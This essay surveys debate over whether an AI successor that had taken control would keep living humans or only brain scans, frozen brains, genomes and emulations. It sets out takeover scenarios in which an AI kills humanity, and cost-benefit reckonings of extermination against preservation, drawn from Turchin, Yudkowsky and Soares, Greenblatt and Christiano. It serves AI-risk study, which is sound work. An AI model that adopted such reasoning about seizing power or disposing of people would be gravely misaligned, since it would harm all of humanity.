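# Whether brain scans, archives and simulations would substitute for keeping living humans

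## The question and the kinds of archive

AI systems may one day run most of what people run now. A *successor* is an AI system, or a group of them, that effectively controls the future in humanity's place. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely a successor is and what goals it would have. Many of them worry less about a hostile successor than about one that is indifferent to people and has other uses for the land, energy and matter they depend on.

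Some people think that even an indifferent successor might keep humanity, because humans would be useful to it. Such a reason is *instrumental*, meaning that it is a reason to keep something because it serves a further goal, as an office keeps a spare printer. Nobody has to value the printer for itself. A *preservation argument* is an argument that a successor would have instrumental reasons to keep humanity in existence. Its supporters, some of whom have written open letters to future AI systems, usually give these reasons:

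- Knowledge: humans are a known case of an intelligent species that evolved, so studying them could help a successor predict what it will meet in space.
- Backup: humans may turn out to have a use that nobody has thought of yet, or could restart things if the successor's own systems failed.
- Independent judgement: human minds work differently from the successor's and might notice its mistakes.
- Reputation with other powers: aliens, rival AIs or whoever might be running the world as a simulation may trust a successor more if it spared its makers.
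- Precedent: a successor will probably build new AIs itself, and it is safer in a world where creations do not destroy their creators.
- Agreements with humans: people can offer something in return for survival, and a successor may gain by striking such a bargain and keeping it.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) gives the longest list of uses for humans, from providing clues about alien AIs to sorting garbage. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) covers backup (which it calls "option value"), reputation, precedent and negotiation, and its offers include continuing to produce training data. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) adds that a successor might do well to keep "a diversity of cognitive approaches". A reader commenting on the 2017 version of Turchin's paper wrote that a mind with too little outside input goes insane because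 nothing external corrects it.

### The archive objection as a test

*Living humans* are biological people who are alive, act for themselves and can have descendants. An *archive* is stored material that is not running or growing, such as texts, recordings, genomes, frozen cells, preserved brains or scans of brains. The *archive objection* is the reply that stored or simulated humans would satisfy a successor's reasons for keeping humans, and would take fewer resources than living ones. If the objection is right, a preservation argument could be sound and still justify keeping only the records.

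Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve "our brains in amber" or keep a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

The objection has force because arguments for preserving humans tend to compare keeping people with killing them. Turchin writes this comparison as an equation. It adds up the AI's gains from keeping humans: pleasing anyone who may be running it in a simulation, honouring an implicit bargain with other minds, and any other uses humans have. It then subtracts the security the AI would gain by removing a human threat, and the value of humans' atoms and habitat. If the total is above zero, killing humanity is a mistake.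 But the equation has no term for a third option, in which the AI scans everyone, stores the scans and then takes their atoms.

Putting that option in changes the sum. The *extra value* of living humans is what they give a successor beyond what an archive gives, and their *extra cost* is what they cost beyond what an archive costs. Keeping them alive pays only if

(value of living humans − value of archive) > (cost of living humans − cost of archive)

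or, in short, extra value > extra cost. The units are whatever the successor is trying to get more of.

Suppose a shop has switched to new accounting software and its old bookkeeper has retired. The owner can pay the bookkeeper $200 a month to stay on call, and estimates that the answers would be worth $260 a month, a gain of $60 over having no help. But the bookkeeper also left thorough notes, which cost $5 a month to store and answer nearly all of the same questions, making them worth $230 a month. Compared with the notes, the bookkeeper adds $30 of value for an extra $195, so the owner should keep the notes and end the retainer. If the shop's insurer gave a discount of $250 a month for having someone available who actually kept the old books, the notes wouldn't qualify. The bookkeeper's extra value would then rise to $280, and the retainer would be worth paying.

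A reason, then, favours keeping living people only to the extent that an archive can't serve it, however important the reason is. Knowledge about humans might be worth a great deal to a successor and still add nothing to the left-hand side if an archive supplied all of it. A fairly minor reason counts in full if only living people can serve it. Reasons can also add up, since the successor could maintain one population for several purposes. Each value has to be weighted by its probability. For example, the value of a good reputation among aliens has to be multiplied by the chance that there are aliens who care.

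The extra resources needed to keep living humans, rather than only information about them, depend on where the humans live. Turchin estimates that a person could live in a space habitat made from about 10 tons of material. Housing all of humanity would then take around 100 billion tons, which is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. The information about humans would fit into several milligrams. Both amounts are trivial for a successor that can use the solar system's resources, but the habitat estimate applies only if people have left Earth. Leaving them the planet would take far more resources, as Turchin acknowledges.

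Delay may be a larger loss still. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, its author points out that the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, perhaps one every few years. A successor in a hurry to start building on Earth might therefore find it most efficient to digitize everyone now and restore them when it is more convenient. Even on Turchin's low figure, the small sacrifice needed to keep living humans would outweigh the benefit if they added no extra value.

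### What could stand in for living people

Cultural records such as books, films, databases and the Internet are the cheapest substitute, and they already exist. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* proposes burying a store of them near one of the Moon's poles, under a beacon image on the surface, with smaller copies aboard spacecraft and in old, stable rock on Earth. Such a store would lack whatever people never recorded, which is most of what any one person knows. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains into computers, gives the example of a diary, which contains far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the writer's brain.

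Genomes and frozen cells hold instructions for building human bodies. A genome can be stored as a file containing a long string of DNA letters, while a frozen cell keeps the same string inside biological machinery that may start growing again after a thaw. Neither contains memories or a language, and neither can raise a child. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* sketches what a successor would have to add to genetic data to restart humanity, namely Internet archives to restore the culture and, at first, a "fake society" of AIs pretending to be human. The people who grew up in that society would be living humans, but not the same people who lived before.

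Preserved brains and brain scans are archives of particular people. A preserved brain is the organ itself, kept from decaying by chemicals or cold. A *brain scan* is a stored description of one person's brain, detailed enough in principle to rebuild its workings. Hospital methods such as functional MRI fall far short of this because they cannot pick out individual neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the kind of scanning that can, but it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The resulting map shows which neurons connect to which, but it leaves out most of the molecular detail that determines how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires, such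 as the types of receptor at each connection. A preserved brain might still hold some of that detail for a better scanner to read later.

An *emulation* is a running computer process that reproduces the workings of one particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, require the process to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so matching behaviour is not enough. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but a faithful emulation would have the person's memories and skills, and it could respond to questions that nobody had thought to ask while the person was alive. It would have no biological body and could not have children in the ordinary way. Whoever controlled the computer could pause, copy or edit the emulation.

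*Simulated people* are running models that behave like humans, whether or not they copy a particular brain. They include emulations, but a successor could also create characters who copy nobody, for instance to populate the historical simulations that forum users debated in 2012. These characters would require no scans and would reflect general patterns of human behaviour rather than any actual person. A language model trained on someone's diary is a borderline case, since it imitates one writer without reproducing that writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a true emulation, which would either find the memory or report that there was none.

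Records, genomes, frozen cells, preserved brains and brain scans are *dormant*, meaning they are stored but not running, so nobody experiences anything and nothing gets done. Emulations and simulated people are running, though an emulation becomes dormant if someone saves it to disk and stops the program. Strictly speaking, only the dormant kinds are archives, but the archive objection also covers the running kinds. The same inequality applies to them, with the running substitute in place of the archive.

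Dormant archives need little upkeep. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that the kind of flask used for frozen brains loses about 1% of its liquid nitrogen a day, so somebody has to top it up every few days or perhaps every couple of weeks. Running minds use computing power continuously, but frozen brains cannot spot errors, repair machines or agree to anything. A successor could also combine the two approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares mention scenarios in which an AI runs emulations of humans "every once in a while" under controlled conditions.

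### Usefulness and survival

Whether an archive would serve the successor depends on the successor's goals, and can be worked out from the inequality once the values and costs are filled in. The archive's usefulness has no bearing on whether an archived humanity has persisted. That depends on what it takes for people, or a species, to go on existing.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has an ending in which an archive serves the AI's purposes but does not secure humanity's future. In mid-2030 the AI in control releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, and its drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for "future study or revival". Five years later, genomes and brain scans sit in a memory bank and no human being is alive. The AI can study humans whenever it likes and has kept the option of bringing them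 back. The scenario closes with a glorious future for the civilization that began on Earth, "but not with us".

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a stranger case, in which an AI keeps a record of the humans it has killed and sells a copy to aliens it meets far out in space. The aliens then run digital humans in a kind of zoo. The sale settles whether the record was useful to the AI, but the digital humans could still debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died".

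Conversely, suppose that a successor emulates every person on Earth, destroys the bodies, and runs the emulations in comfort from then on. Anyone who thinks that a faithful copy continues the life of the original will conclude that humanity has survived. But if the successor wanted to impress aliens who care about how it treated its biological makers, the emulations might fail to do so, because the aliens would find no biological humans on Earth. Such observers may care about *provenance*, the history of a person or population, and in particular whether that person or population existed continuously or was recreated. Even a rebuilt biological population might not satisfy them. Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens could tell recently created humans from the remnants of an exterminated civilization, perhaps because the aliens had picked up Earth's old radio signals.

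Persistence can also mean different things for individuals and for humanity as a whole. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, describes the argument that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space, "preserving something of humanity" even if humanity on Earth ends. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further and holds that restarting humanity from genetic data and Internet archives would preserve its future, even though everyone now living would have been killed. People who care mainly about those alive today will find little comfort in that, but it might count as survival for those who care about there being humans at all, with human genes and something like a human culture.

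## The view that an archive would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligent AI would have much use for humans in any form. They argue first that living humans are a poor means to almost any end, and second that even if an AI did want something human, an archive might be enough.

### Humans as a means to an end

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares start from what the AI wants and ask how it could get more of that with fewer resources. They think people who hope to be useful reason in the other direction, picturing a pleasant outcome and then looking for a motive that would lead an AI to it. Anyone who looks hard enough will find such a motive, but the search ignores everything else the AI could do with the same resources. Usefulness would save humanity only if humans were the best way to satisfy some preference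 the AI has, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that for almost any preference they are not.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence from narrow tasks. A human chess player with an AI's help plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often do worse than the AI alone. These tasks have right answers, so they are a weak test of jobs where the human's role is to think differently. They argue separately that even if a superintelligence did benefit from diverse advice, it could design AI minds that differed from each other far more than humans do and took less energy to run.

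In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI wouldn't have to keep people as trading partners, although an economist might reply that someone who is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. The AI could take a person apart and use the atoms to build a better partner, or a drone that works without payment. He says one big reason people still keep cows is that nobody yet knows how to reassemble a cow's parts into something more useful, and cultured meat may change that. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and horses remain because some people like them.

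Humans don't have to be the best at anything for a successor to keep them, so long as they add more than the successor gives up by keeping them. The efficiency argument against keeping them rests on what the successor gives up. If the matter and energy that keep humans alive could do something better, the successor loses whatever that better use would have produced. The size of that loss depends on how little humans could live on.

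### Goals that involve humans in particular

An AI could not meet some goals with a mind of its own design, because those goals are about humans. For example, a successor AI might find people fascinating or want to remember where it came from.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence probably wouldn't feel fascination. Chess programs win without a drive to win, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without curiosity. If it did feel fascination, it could do more interesting things with the same matter, such as building new minds to study. They add that if the AI did find something close to humans the most fascinating thing possible, the outcome would probably be horrible.

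An interest in history would save living people only if the AI cared about preserving its past and wanted humans alive for that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think this combination very unlikely. An AI that cared about preserving its past but didn't want humans alive for it could keep their brains "in amber" or a digital file of their atoms. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect AI to kill everyone and keep nothing.

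In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, and plausible that it would save people's brain-states to sell to aliens. But he expects an AI that cared in this way to build an optimized facsimile of humanity. He compares it to people who set out to preserve the environment and end up redesigning it, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. A commenter under Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar comparison to someone who wants a pet but settles for a plush toy.

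Another commenter there argues that scans would be worth more than living people. When the AI has to choose, it won't know which other powers exist or what they would pay for. Scans could go to the widest range of buyers, and the AI could use its records to reconstruct the solar system for any buyer who wanted one. It would lose only those who insist on an unbroken provenance, which the commenter calls "a very weirdly specific thing to care that strongly about". Some buyers might even prefer a pristine copy to a population that had spent millions of years in bad conditions. If that is right, the AI should prefer the archive even if it saved no resources. But this argument depends on a guess about what unknown buyers want, as does the opposite argument.

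### The cold-storage reply

Turchin has argued the point with another forum user, who said that a "matrioshka brain" could wipe out humanity with very little risk or lost benefit if it kept a few yottabytes of data in cold storage. A matrioshka brain is a computer built as nested shells around a star, using nearly all of the star's energy. The data would encode people's genomes and connectomes (maps of which neurons connect to which), so that the computer could recreate humans if it ever needed them. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, so a few yottabytes would hold a few hundred terabytes for each living person.

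The user compared this to killing bacteria, where a person loses nothing as long as anything the bacteria might have provided could be invented or discovered again. Turchin objected that most people aren't biologists looking for new antibiotics, and that a biologist who was would build a lab. He also thought the comparison missed the main reason for an AI to spare humans, which is to avoid a small risk to itself, for instance from aliens or from whoever is running a simulation. The user granted that this might turn out to be a good enough reason, but asked whether any given AI would know or believe that when it had to decide.

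Turchin's better reply was that scanning billions of brains would take a lot of resources for an AI that had only just taken over. It might have to keep people alive until it had more resources, and by then it would have much less need of their atoms. The other user agreed that scanning might be too demanding early on, but pointed out that freezing brains or preserving them in plastic should take very few resources compared with housing everyone in space. An AI could preserve the brains first and scan them centuries later. That would avoid the early demand on resources, but the archive's value would then depend on how much of a person the preservation method keeps.

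### The ladder of costs

Both sides agree that sparing the Earth would require the most resources from a successor, keeping everyone alive somewhere else would require fewer, and keeping only information would require the fewest. Turchin compares these options by mass, while Greenblatt compares them by the share of all the resources the AIs could ever reach.

| What the successor keeps | Mass (Turchin) | Share of long-run resources (Greenblatt) |
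| --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth as a planet | 6 × 10²¹ tons | probably less than one billionth |
| Everyone, in a habitat or shelters | about 100 billion tons | less than for the Earth |
| A small group of people | several thousand tons or less | no estimate |
| Only data (Turchin) or uploads (Greenblatt) | several milligrams | about one trillionth, perhaps less |

Turchin puts the International Space Station at 300 tons for six people, or 50 tons each, and lowers this to 10 tons each by assuming that an AI could build more efficiently. For a population rounded up to 10 billion, the total is 100 billion tons, and the Earth weighs 60 billion times as much. At 10 tons each, a base of several thousand tons would hold a few hundred people.

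The milligram figure assumes storage dense enough to hold exabytes of data in that mass. An exabyte is a millionth of a yottabyte, so the forum user's archive would weigh several kilograms at the same density. The habitat figure is also imprecise. On the forum, Turchin described a roomier station, with an apartment for each person, whose share of the Earth was one billionth, about 60 times the share in his paper.

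Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, bases his figures on how long keeping humans alive would delay the AIs. The AIs' expanding industry would kill people as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans or by taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. To avoid this, the AIs could expand at full speed until they had the capacity to build shelters, then pause to move everyone in before continuing. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The galaxies lost in that time would probably amount to well under a billionth of everything within reach. Sparing the Earth would mean doing more of the expansion in space, which he thinks would probably delay the AIs by less than a year and at most three.

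Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives a similar estimate in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one billionth and one trillionth more resources. Like Greenblatt, he reasons from a delay of about a month, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

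The two columns differ on how much an archive saves. Turchin's habitat weighs more than 10¹⁹ times as much as his data, whereas Greenblatt's figures imply that living people need at most about a thousand times the resources that uploads do. Most of this difference disappears if the main loss comes from delay rather than from the matter used, because rounding up and scanning billions of people also takes time. If a year of delay loses about a billionth of the available resources, then giving up a trillionth allows roughly nine hours, which seems short for scanning everyone on Earth unless the expansion continues in the meantime. Greenblatt writes in the comments that the delays for sheltering people and for scanning them seem comparable. The archive's advantage could therefore range from a factor of a thousand to almost nothing.

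Uploads use the fewest resources when nobody runs them. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes suggests that the AI could leave them paused until it met another space-faring AI that valued biological minds. Greenblatt replies that running a few would use so little that any motive at all to run them would be enough.

### Why a tiny cost might still be too much

Greenblatt concludes from his figures that even a very slight wish to keep people alive would often be enough to save them, including their bodies. Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose only that share of the sunlight by leaving a gap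 for the Earth. Yudkowsky argues that the 
small size of the share doesn't mean a superintelligence would give it up, just as Bernard Arnault doesn't give $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion fortune, to everyone who wants it.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still refuse to preserve Earth, because it would always prefer the galaxy it would have to give up. The commenter compares it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than giving 1% of the pantry to apples. Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, where the AI is willing to spend a small fraction of its wealth on humans however rich it becomes. Some human charity works like that, but nobody knows whether a successor AI's caring would.

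Another commenter tried to estimate, in absolute terms, how much computing an AI would forgo by keeping one human alive. The commenter assumed that a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that mass to live in minimal comfort, which comes to 8 tons, close to Turchin's 10. At 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, the same matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations for every second of that person's life. The commenter estimated that all existing computers would need 3 billion years to perform that many. The figure for operations per kilogram is a rough guess, and the total matters only to an AI that always has a use for more computing, though any saving would be worthwhile to such an AI.

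Living people may also be dangerous to the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to catch every attempt. A dormant archive can't attempt anything, so keeping one instead would spare the AI from guarding people as well as housing them.

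Greenblatt lists cases in which an AI would lose a lot from even a short delay. It might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it wanted, or it might be racing other AIs and fall behind if it stopped to build shelters. These cases weaken the argument that an AI would keep humans alive, but they favor an archive only if preserving brains is quicker than building shelters. Otherwise, an AI in that much of a hurry would do neither.

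### What the letter writers concede

Letters to future AIs argue for keeping humanity alive, but they also cover the case where that argument fails. Turchin argues for sparing people partly because each of them holds unique information, which would be easy to save by uploading and might be almost impossible to reconstruct once lost. He writes that the AI could store human history and DNA for billions of years and return humans to life if it needed them. This is a good reason not to destroy the information, but an AI could keep it in an archive without keeping humans alive.

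In a section of his letter headed "Kill us in a reversible way", Turchin recommends that if the AI must kill humanity, it freeze people's brains, or at least scan them and keep the contents almost forever. He also asks it to wait as long as possible, because it may discover new uses for humans and because atoms and computation will probably be cheaper in the distant future.

Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and Miller make a stricter appeal, asking that an AI determined to kill humanity at least make sure it has the technical ability to bring people back. A store of frozen brains that nobody yet knew how to revive would meet Turchin's request but not theirs.

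Their letter also asks the AI whether keeping humans would really cost more than eliminating and then resurrecting them. An archive costs whatever it takes to make and store, plus the cost of revival multiplied by the chance that the successor ever wants to revive anyone. It is the cheaper choice if

cost of storage + (chance of revival × cost of revival) < cost of keeping people alive

If storage costs almost nothing and there is a 1% chance that humans turn out to be needed, the archive is the more expensive option only if revival costs more than about 100 times as much as keeping everyone alive. This is a problem for the backup argument, which appeals to uses that nobody has thought of yet, because the case for the archive gets stronger as those uses become less likely. Miller and colleagues also argue that humans would be much less inclined to trust an AI that had killed and revived them,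 which this calculation leaves out.

One reader of the appeal, answering in the role of an AI with no interest in people, said it would probably keep humans around "in some form" while it was unsure whether they could help, but that it expected to become able to find out. Another reader seems to have given up on persuading the AI, and posted a petition to be read after humanity is gone, asking whoever finds it to consider reviving the species. Turchin doesn't regard storage as a good outcome. In the forum exchange, he wanted people to state publicly that an AI that merely freezes everyone is not friendly.

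### What the view assumes

The cost comparison assumes that the archive would contain whatever the successor later wants. Turchin argues for sparing the Earth on the grounds that nobody knows which information will turn out to be critical, so a careful AI should preserve all of it. By that standard an archive of people has to be complete, and whether brain scans can be complete is an open technical question. The forum user who proposed cold storage asked for less, since a successor can do without anything it could work out again for itself. It could probably rediscover all of human mathematics, but not a particular person's memories of her grandmother.

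The archive would also have to stay readable for as long as the successor might need it, which could be billions of years. It is small enough that the successor could put a copy on every probe it launched, which would protect against accidents that happen in one place. Copies would help less against a mistake in the original scan, which they would all share, or against the successor deleting them all if its goals changed. Frozen brains are more vulnerable, since nobody can copy them before scanning them.

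Finally, the view assumes that information alone would give the successor what it wants from humans. That is plausible if it wants to study how humans evolved or to sell a record of them. It is less obvious if it wants to keep its promises or protect its reputation, since a complete archive of the people it had dealt with would record that it had killed them.

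## The view that living humans would still be worth keeping

The archive objection works only if storing copies of people, instead of keeping them alive, would save the successor AI a meaningful amount of resources. Linch, a forum commenter, tentatively argues that it wouldn't, because the difference is about zero for a power that can draw on the whole reachable universe. So a preference strong enough to make an AI save brain states should also be strong enough to make it keep the people alive, especially since people so clearly want that. This argument assumes that the AI has some motive to preserve people and addresses only what that motive would lead it to do.

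### How small the gap is

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Greenblatt estimates that uploads would take about a trillionth of a successor's resources and living people at most a billionth. On Christiano's scale, that is like humanity as a whole spending about $100 a year on uploads or up to $100,000 a year on living people.

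An AI could be willing to devote enough resources to store humans as uploads but not enough to keep them alive, but only if how much it cared fell within a narrow range. Suppose an AI will devote some share of its resources to humans, between all of them and the trillionth that uploads require, and that each power of ten in that range is equally likely. Nine of those twelve powers of ten would support living people as well. The odds may not be spread this evenly, but they would have to be concentrated in the other three for the archive to be the likely result. Christiano made a similar point in an exchange with Soares. He thought that the difference between dying and being stored was important if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness, but that at a billionth humans didn't have to die at all.

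Yudkowsky accepts that keeping people alive would take little energy. In his essay about the Sun, he notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone, which is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. But he argues that no superintelligence would want to use the energy that way.

A small fraction can still be a large amount. The reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, so a billionth of it is four galaxies. If the AI loses one galaxy for every three years of delay, it loses about 3% of a galaxy in a month, or roughly 3 billion stars if the galaxy is like ours.

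Turchin and the forum user who proposed cold storage disagreed about how to measure what an AI would gain by killing humans. Turchin thought the gain would shrink with each stage of the AI's growth. It might be very high during the takeover, and still high while the AI wanted Earth's atoms for a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. He put the gain at a trillionth once the sphere was finished, and at something like 10⁻³⁵ once the AI spanned the galaxy. The other user replied that the AI should measure what it could do with the matter in absolute terms, and that a galactic AI could do more with it than a younger one. Turchin answered that the extra matter would be unlikely to change the AI's fate, since that fate can't change 100 billion times as the AI explores 100 billion stars.

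Turchin is probably right about an AI that mostly wants to be safe. But an AI that wants as much computing as possible would value each additional star as much as the first, so the other user's measure fits that AI better.

### What slight caring would pay for

Linch's argument also depends on the AI caring in the way Greenblatt has in mind, where humans get a small share however rich the AI becomes. A critic commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* replied that Greenblatt was assuming a superintelligence would share the human habit of scope insensitivity, which means caring about a small amount of something roughly as much as a large amount. The critic thought a superintelligence was especially unlikely to have this habit because it would damage many of its other abilities. Greenblatt answered that an AI might care about more than how matter ends up arranged. He wrote that even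 fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Another commenter there described two ways an AI could care about humans and still not save them. It might care about a vast number of other things just as much, so that the galaxies it lost by slowing down for humans outweighed the little it could devote to them. Or it might put each block of resources to the use it liked best, which would never be saving humans.

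An AI that gave each cause a billionth of its budget could fund at most a billion causes. Humans would have to be among them, perhaps in competition with whales, chimpanzees and the AI's own earlier versions. If the AI cared about other animals nearly as much as about people, sparing humans alone wouldn't satisfy it, and looking after whole ecosystems would take more of its budget.

How the AI cares about humans also matters. In the exchange with Soares, Christiano said that people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, rather than just liking to have cow-shaped objects around. An AI that cared about humans in this way would have to consider that most of them don't want to be killed and scanned. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. It would not seek to create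 humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. An archive would not satisfy that value. But if an AI saved brain states only because it hoped to sell them, that motive would give it no reason to keep people alive, and Linch's argument would fail.

Soares doubts that an AI that cared about humans would care in the right way, because there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences and most might go badly for the creature. He suspects that people who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them.

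Greenblatt has become a little less hopeful since writing *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In a later comment there, he estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would intrinsically care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave a 75% chance that trade with other powers would make this spending worthwhile for them, provided that the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

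### Two chances in a million

Turchin argues that even an AI that cared about no one would have a reason to preserve humans. He thinks a young AI should put the chance that it is in a simulation at 10% or more, and the chance that it will meet aliens at around 10%. In each case, he estimates a 10% chance that preserving humans would affect what happens to the AI. Each case therefore contributes 1%, so preserving humans would remove a risk of about 2% to the AI's survival.

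An archive might remove nearly all of that risk by itself. Suppose that only one part in ten thousand of it depends on people being alive. The extra value of living humans is then

0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002

or two chances in a million of avoiding destruction. If destruction would cost the AI everything it could ever have reached, those two chances are worth two millionths of everything.

| | Share of everything reachable | Out of 4 billion galaxies |
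| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra value of living humans | 2 in a million | 8,000 |
| Extra cost, high estimate | 1 in a billion | 4 |
| Extra cost, low estimate | 1 in a trillion | 0.004 |

So even on the high estimate, keeping people alive would be worth 2,000 times its cost. The AI would break even if one part in 20 million of Turchin's 2% depended on people being alive.

Counting galaxies instead of shares makes no difference here, because a threat to the AI's survival is a threat to all of its galaxies. The objection about absolute amounts is much stronger against reasons with a fixed value. If the AI expected to learn something from living humans that was worth one galaxy to it, that would be enough to justify keeping them under the low estimate of the resources required, but far too little under the high one.

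The weak point is the one part in ten thousand, which is only a supposition, and Turchin's own percentages are guesses too. In a comment on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reader compares the letter's reasons to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the reward is so large that the expected value seems to favour paying. Many people think a sensible agent would refuse, and an AI might have a rule of ignoring any chance below, say, one in 100,000. It would then treat the two chances in a million as zero and take the small but certain saving from the archive.

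It can be reasonable to act on probabilities this low. People fasten their seat belts for trips on which the chance of a fatal crash is less than one in a million, but they know from crash statistics that seat belts help. A successor wouldn't know whether keeping people alive helped, because some powers might reward it for doing so while others might prefer untouched copies in storage. One critic of Greenblatt compares this to a problem with Pascal's wager, which has to account for many gods with different demands. The one part in ten thousand has to be what remains after subtracting the powers that prefer copies from those that reward keeping people alive, and it could be zero or negative.

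Living people might also add to the risk. On these numbers, they would not be worth keeping if they had more than a two-in-a-million chance of destroying the AI, for instance by building a rival to it. Christiano thinks the danger is tiny for a successor firmly in control. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body.

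Christiano accepts that a weaker AI might have trouble making sure that humans weren't a threat without killing them. If humans had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating it, that danger would be 500 times the benefit in the table. So the comparison favours living humans only once the AI is secure.

### Whether there is a good time to replace people

Turchin argues that a young AI couldn't easily scan everyone and that an older one would hardly need their atoms. This timing protects people only if there is no stage in between when the AI can archive everyone and still has a pressing use for Earth.

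An AI would probably go through a stage when it could preserve human brains but still wanted more material. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that machines could take Mercury apart for solar collectors in 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four, because each batch of collectors would power the digging for the next. Partway through a project like that, an AI would still want more material, but it would have enormous industrial capacity and could surely preserve brains, even if it couldn't read them yet.

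Preserving everyone's brain quickly would still be a big job. To get through 8 billion people in a month, the AI would have to process about 3,000 brains a second. To save people alive in the same time, it would have to move them into shelters at that rate, and the shelters would have to keep working afterwards.

During the takeover itself, archiving people has little advantage over keeping them alive. Greenblatt points out in his discussion of uploads that an AI gives up the same thing in both cases if it avoids killing people while seizing power. Dead people can't be scanned unless someone gets to their brains quickly, so an AI that saw mass killing as its safest route to power might lose much of the archive along with the people. Because scanning would be difficult at an early stage, an AI could spare everyone for a while, or kill them and keep nothing.

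The early stage might also last longer than Turchin's argument needs. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first AIs to match humans might fear building a superintelligence they couldn't align with their own interests, and hold off for decades. In the meantime, they would have to live alongside billions of people. But these AIs wouldn't have an overwhelming advantage over humans, so this is also when the two sides would be most dangerous to each other.

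### Killing people can't be undone

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. Chakrabarti argues that the successor should keep its options open because it should expect to learn much more than it knows now, especially if it plans to turn whole planets into computers. For example, it might discover a universal morality under which biological life has value.

An AI successor that keeps people alive can still archive them later. If it keeps only the archive, it might not be able to bring them back. Uploads might attract more buyers, but the AI could make uploads while also keeping people alive. Even if scanning destroyed the brain, the AI could scan people after they died naturally and build an archive over a few generations without killing anyone.

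An AI could also use living humans to check its records. Suppose that every scan missed some chemical that affects how people form memories. While people are alive, the AI can run a few emulations, notice that they behave differently from real people, and look for the cause. After everyone is dead, it can compare the emulations only with each other and with whatever else it recorded, so a fault that they all share would look like a normal human trait.

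Some gaps in an archive show up only when someone asks a new question. Museums have skins and eggs of the great auk, a seabird that people hunted to extinction in the nineteenth century, before anyone could record sound. No amount of work on the skins will recover its call. A successor would keep far better records than the hunters did, but it would still have to decide what to record before knowing every question it might ask. It could try to avoid the problem by recording everything down to the molecules, but the archive would then be larger and take longer to produce.

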